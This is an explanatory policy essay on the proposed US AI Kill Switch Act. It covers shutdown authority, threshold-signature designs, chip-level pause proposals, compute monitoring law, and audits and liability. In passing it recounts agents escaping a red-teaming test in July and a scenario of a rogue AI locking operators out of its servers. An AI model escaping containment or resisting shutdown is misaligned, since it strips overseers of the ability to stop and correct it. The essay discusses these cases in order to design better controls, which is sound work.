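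In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the sponsors argue that no law requires the developers of the most powerful models to keep a working way to intervene. OpenAI's experience in July supports their case, since the company needed nine days to find and stop every version of the models involved.

Supporters also expect a commercial benefit. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, compares shutdown controls to the brakes that let cars go fast, and predicts that developers who can stop their agents will win customers from those who can't. If so, companies already have a reason to build the controls. The sponsors also cite a poll in which 86 per cent of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability, but those voters may not all support letting Homeland Security order a shutdown.

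Their best argument comes from an order the government gave without such a law. On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut all foreign nationals off from its two newest models. Anthropic could not check the nationality of so many users, so the order in effect shut the models down worldwide. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's conclusion that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent framework for deciding when to use it. Lieu's office complains that Commerce had to "awkwardly use an export law".

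The government can therefore already stop some models, and the bill would at least require officials to identify an incident, choose a proportionate response and report to Congress. But it would not change Commerce's export powers, so officials could still use whichever law restricted them less.

The bill would probably not have authorised the June order either. According to the sponsors, Commerce acted because of how well the models could hack, not because of an incident. As written, the bill may cover neither the June shutdown nor the July break-in, though the sponsors say it addresses both.

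### Is it another Clipper chip?

*The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* (O'Grady, 2026), published by CyberScoop, makes the best-known case against the bill. O'Grady, a senior analyst at the law firm Venable and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law, calls a mandated kill switch a backdoor, a deliberate vulnerability that attackers will look for and defenders will usually fail to protect. The damage from a stolen switch would grow as banks, power grids and water systems come to depend on agents.

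O'Grady concedes that the comparison is imperfect because Clipper threatened the confidentiality of messages, whereas the bill threatens the availability of AI systems. A more important difference is that Clipper would have given the government access to conversations that no third party could otherwise decrypt. A model provider already controls its own service, and Anthropic withdrew two models in June without a mandated switch. The bill gives the department no direct connection to the controls, so officials would send an order and the company's staff would carry it out. An intruder who wants to take a frontier model offline can already attack the systems those staff use.

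Providers already have this power, so the risk to assess is what the duty would add to it. The duty might well concentrate it further. Stopping every copy of a model may now take several teams and systems. A company facing fines of $20 million a day has good reason to build a single control that stops every copy at once, which would work better in an emergency but also be more useful to a thief. The department must also publish voluntary shutdown standards, and if most companies followed the same design, they could share the same flaw. Staff who expected urgent government orders might also obey a forged one.

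Companies can reduce these risks by requiring two employees to approve a shutdown, verifying a digital signature on every order, and keeping the most drastic actions separate from a simple pause. But no security measure at a company can protect it from a genuine order given for a bad reason. The bill increases that risk the most, and the Clipper comparison tends to obscure it because it is mostly about hackers.

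O'Grady is more persuasive about foreign customers, who may not want agents that Washington can turn off. Their objection is to the government's authority, so it would hold even if nobody ever hacked the switch. Still, a foreign buyer who lost access in June might prefer a power with written conditions to one without them.

Some of O'Grady's supporting points are weaker. O'Grady writes that the Clipper flaw let unauthorised parties exploit the backdoor, but Blaze's experiments showed that the chip's own users could evade the backdoor. O'Grady also writes that the Chip Security Act mandates a kill switch, although the version a House committee passed in March bars that reading.

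The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) describes a rogue AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out the people trying to stop it. This scenario is a useful test for a switch, although the article treats it as science fiction. A switch that depended on those passwords would fail when the company needed it, so a reliable one would need separate credentials and probably separate hardware. The bill requires a "technical capability" to shut the system down, but does not specify that this must work on a system that resists.

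### What each key holder could do in bad faith

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warn that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who could order a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. These questions are hard to settle separately, because a person who can safely control one account may be a poor choice to control every chip in a country. The table shows what four kinds of key holder could do in bad faith. The hardware column assumes that chips need operating licences, as in the designs described earlier.

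| Key holder | Application layer | Operating-system layer | Hardware layer | Network layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Removes the harness's limits and lets the agent attack others | Runs the agent without a sandbox | Tampers with the chip to avoid the licence | Routes the agent's traffic around the gateway |
| Company | Suspends a competitor's account | Blocks rival agents through an update | Withholds licences from customers who also buy elsewhere | Slows a rival's agents |
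| Government | Orders a provider to cut off a newspaper | Orders an update that blocks a program nationwide | Withholds licences from another country | Disconnects a region during protests |
| Several parties jointly | Agree to cut off a common opponent, or protect an ally's agents | Agree to block a program in all their countries | Agree to idle an outsider's chips, or block a stop that others need | Agree to disconnect an outsider |

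When acting in bad faith, an owner does harm mainly by refusing to stop their own agent, whereas the other three do harm mainly by stopping someone else's. The owner should therefore give the stop order in ordinary cases, but someone else must also be able to stop a criminal owner's agent.

The more easily customers can leave a company, the less it can abuse the power to stop their agents. The small firm in the purchasing example might move its agent to another model within days. Changing its operating system would be harder, and if one manufacturer's chips ran nearly every available model, the firm would have no real alternative. People can't leave a government so easily, so they rely on courts, elections and the press, which work slowly and don't protect foreigners much.

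The layer at which a stop order acts matters at least as much as who can give it. The harm a government could do with this power ranges from silencing one customer, if it can only suspend an account, to threatening a country, if it controls chip licences. The bill falls between these extremes because an order could reach all of one provider's customers but not people who run their own models. Any power that reaches further needs more people to agree to its use.

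### Three signatures out of five

One way to require agreement is to give five holders a private key each and require three signatures on every order. The provider's control system stores the five matching public keys. An order names the model, the action and an expiry time. Holders who agree sign that exact text, and the system carries out the order once it has counted three valid signatures. A thief with only one or two private keys can't stop anything. The stored public keys need protection too, because an intruder who replaced them, as the intruders at Juniper replaced a constant, could issue stop orders alone.

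Another design splits a single key into five shares, any three of which are enough to produce a signature. The key is the point where a parabola crosses the vertical axis, and each share is a different point on that parabola. Three points determine a parabola, but infinitely many parabolas pass through any two, so two shares aren't enough to find the key. Holders can produce the signature without bringing their shares together, so the complete key never has to exist on one machine.

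Suppose somebody proposes a wrongful order, and each holder has a 10 per cent chance of signing it because of bribery, deception or a stolen key. In a real emergency, each has a 20 per cent chance of failing to sign in time. If the holders act independently, the chance that at least three of the five sign the wrongful order is:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.009

The 10 at the start is the number of ways to choose three holders from five. A necessary order fails if at least three holders don't sign:

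10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058

The same calculation for other thresholds gives these results:

| Signatures needed | A wrongful order succeeds | A necessary order fails |
|---|---|---|
| A single holder | 10% | 20% |
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.03% |
| 2 of 5 | 8% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 6% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 26% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 67% |

Requiring signatures from three of five holders prevents more wrongful orders than relying on a single holder, and it also fails in fewer emergencies. Raising the threshold further prevents a few more wrongful orders but causes many more failures. A four-of-five rule would fail in a quarter of emergencies, so it suits only actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting a model.

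These figures assume that the holders decide independently. If one government controls three of the five keys, those three will sign or refuse together, and the other two cannot reach three signatures without them. The chances then go back to 10 and 20 per cent, the same as with a single holder.

One weakness of the AI Kill Switch Act is that the Secretary of Homeland Security must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before giving a stop order, but does not need their agreement. Requiring all three to sign would add much less protection than requiring a judge's signature, because the same president can dismiss any of the three.

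Requiring three signatures also delays an order until the third holder responds, which may be too long when an agent is already inside another company's servers. A reasonable compromise would let one holder order a pause that ends after 24 hours unless three holders extend it. A wrongful pause would then last at most a day, provided that the holder could not repeat it.

### Buterin's weekly signatures

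Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed joint control of AI chips in the January 2025 essay *d/acc: one year later*. Industrial AI hardware would contain a trusted component, but consumer devices would be exempt. The hardware could keep running only if it received weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military affiliation. Buterin wanted this to allow a "soft pause" that would cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two if AI seemed close to causing a catastrophe.

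The signatures would not name particular devices, so permission for one chip would be permission for all of them. This answers the fear that chip controls would be used to punish one country or company, because the three bodies could not single one out. But it also means they could not stop one dangerous data centre without stopping all the others.

If the chips run only while all three bodies sign, any one body can stop them by withholding its signature. With the same illustrative numbers as before, the chance that at least one of the three wrongly withholds is 27 per cent, and the chance that all three keep signing in a real emergency is below 1 per cent. Someone who mainly fears human extinction may accept those odds, but a hospital that depends on a data centre probably would not. Attackers could also cause a shutdown by preventing one body from publishing its signature.

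Buterin preferred making people legally liable for the harm their AI does, and supported the pause only if stronger measures proved necessary. The hardware would also have to resist tampering by its owners, and controls that strong still need research.

### Counting computing power and opening the data

Whoever gives a stop order needs evidence, and a government may want to gather it directly. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) considers how far the US Constitution would let the government demand such information from cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Lu distinguishes between reporting how much computing power a customer uses and opening the customer's data.

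Requiring companies to report the amount would probably be lawful. Cloud companies already record who their customers are, how they pay and what resources they use. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution doesn't protect the phone numbers people dial, because callers give those numbers to the telephone company. Lu expects courts to treat records of computing use the same way. The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech, but it generally lets the government require businesses to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information if doing so isn't unduly burdensome.

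All three companies let customers encrypt their data with keys that the companies don't hold. They also offer confidential computing, which keeps data unreadable to the cloud company even during processing. Lu argues that customers who use these protections can reasonably expect privacy. If a law forced a cloud company to search their data, the company would probably be acting as the government's agent, and the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches would apply. A law that made companies write decryption tools would probably also violate the First Amendment, because it would compel them to write code that contradicts their promises to customers.

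The privacy argument is the stronger of the two, though courts have not yet decided it for encrypted cloud data. Arguing that a decryption tool is speech is riskier, because courts protect code that expresses ideas but not code that only performs a function, and lawyers disagree about which kind encryption is. Apple made a speech argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted it to write software to get into a locked iPhone, but the FBI found another way in before the court ruled.

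Some demands on cloud companies fall between measuring a customer's computing use and inspecting the customer's work. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers who were training large models with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. A company can look up the size of a training run, but it might have to inspect the customer's work to judge whether the finished model could help an attacker.

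By Lu's reasoning, a meter that counts a chip's work is much safer legally than a government gateway that decrypts agents' messages. Stopping a model raises fewer of these legal problems, because it doesn't require anyone to read anything. But Lu acknowledges that the easiest things to measure are not the most closely related to danger.

An agent on a hosted model is a harder case, because the model's provider can already read the agent's messages. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025) suggests that courts may protect those messages anyway. In 2018, the Supreme Court protected location records held by phone companies because the records reveal so much about people's lives, and conversations with an AI can reveal more. A government that wanted agents' full logs would therefore be wise to get a warrant.

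### Audits, liability and security duties

O'Grady would replace the mandated switch with compulsory red-teaming, stronger security requirements and clear rules on liability. The Washington Examiner piece also recommends testing and secure design, along with resilience measures to help hospitals and power companies keep working if an AI system failed or attacked them. Nearly all of these measures would leave the decision to stop with the company.

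Security duties would have helped most in July, because a rule on how to isolate and monitor dangerous tests would have addressed both the shared software service and the missing monitors. Compulsory red-teaming alone would not have helped, because the agents escaped from a red-teaming test.

Liability gives a company a reason to build a good stop switch and use it early, without any official having to understand the technology. Liability works only if the victim can identify the company and the company can pay. If a company with 5 billion dollars in assets causes 50 billion in damage, other people bear nine-tenths of the loss, so the company has too little reason to prevent it. Victims also need evidence, and most of it is in the provider's logs. Nobody told Australia's government about the Medicare breach for months, and it could hardly have sued during that time.

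Reporting duties can supply some of that evidence, but they can also discourage companies from looking. De Mello Barreto points to the American law on child abuse images, which courts have accepted partly because it requires online services to report any they find but not to search for them. Under a similar rule for AI, a company could avoid reports by monitoring less. The AI Kill Switch Act has the same gap, since its 15-day deadline for reporting an incident starts only when the company becomes aware of it.

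Banking law offers another model. American banks must keep certain records and report large transactions. The Supreme Court upheld these duties in 1974, partly because the government still needed legal process to see the records themselves. For AI, de Mello Barreto suggests scanning only for signs of catastrophic misuse, deleting records after a fixed period, forbidding the police to use them for other purposes, and letting users sue over improper access. Central reporting would also help when a banned user moves to another provider and starts again, which a stop order to one provider can't prevent.

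Auditors could test the switch itself by picking a model without warning and timing how long the company takes to find and stop every copy, including those in research systems. A drill like this might have shown OpenAI before July that it could not do so quickly. Congress already has a bill on outside audits and incident reporting, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), though the version introduced in July would stop states from adding their own substantive duties in these areas. One of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, published an outline in November that would keep state laws that offer more protection. Lieu, the main sponsor of the kill switch, is also drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, so he doesn't see audits as a substitute for the switch.

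Congress could adopt only the half of the AI Kill Switch Act that requires companies to be able to stop their models. Auditors would check that they can, and the companies would decide when to do it, under the threat of liability. This would provide most of the safety benefit without creating a new government power. It would fail when a company refused to stop or misjudged the danger, as OpenAI's staff did on 27 June when they let the hacking test continue. A government order could correct such a mistake only if officials knew about it, and under the bill they might not have learned of this one for another 15 days, if at all.
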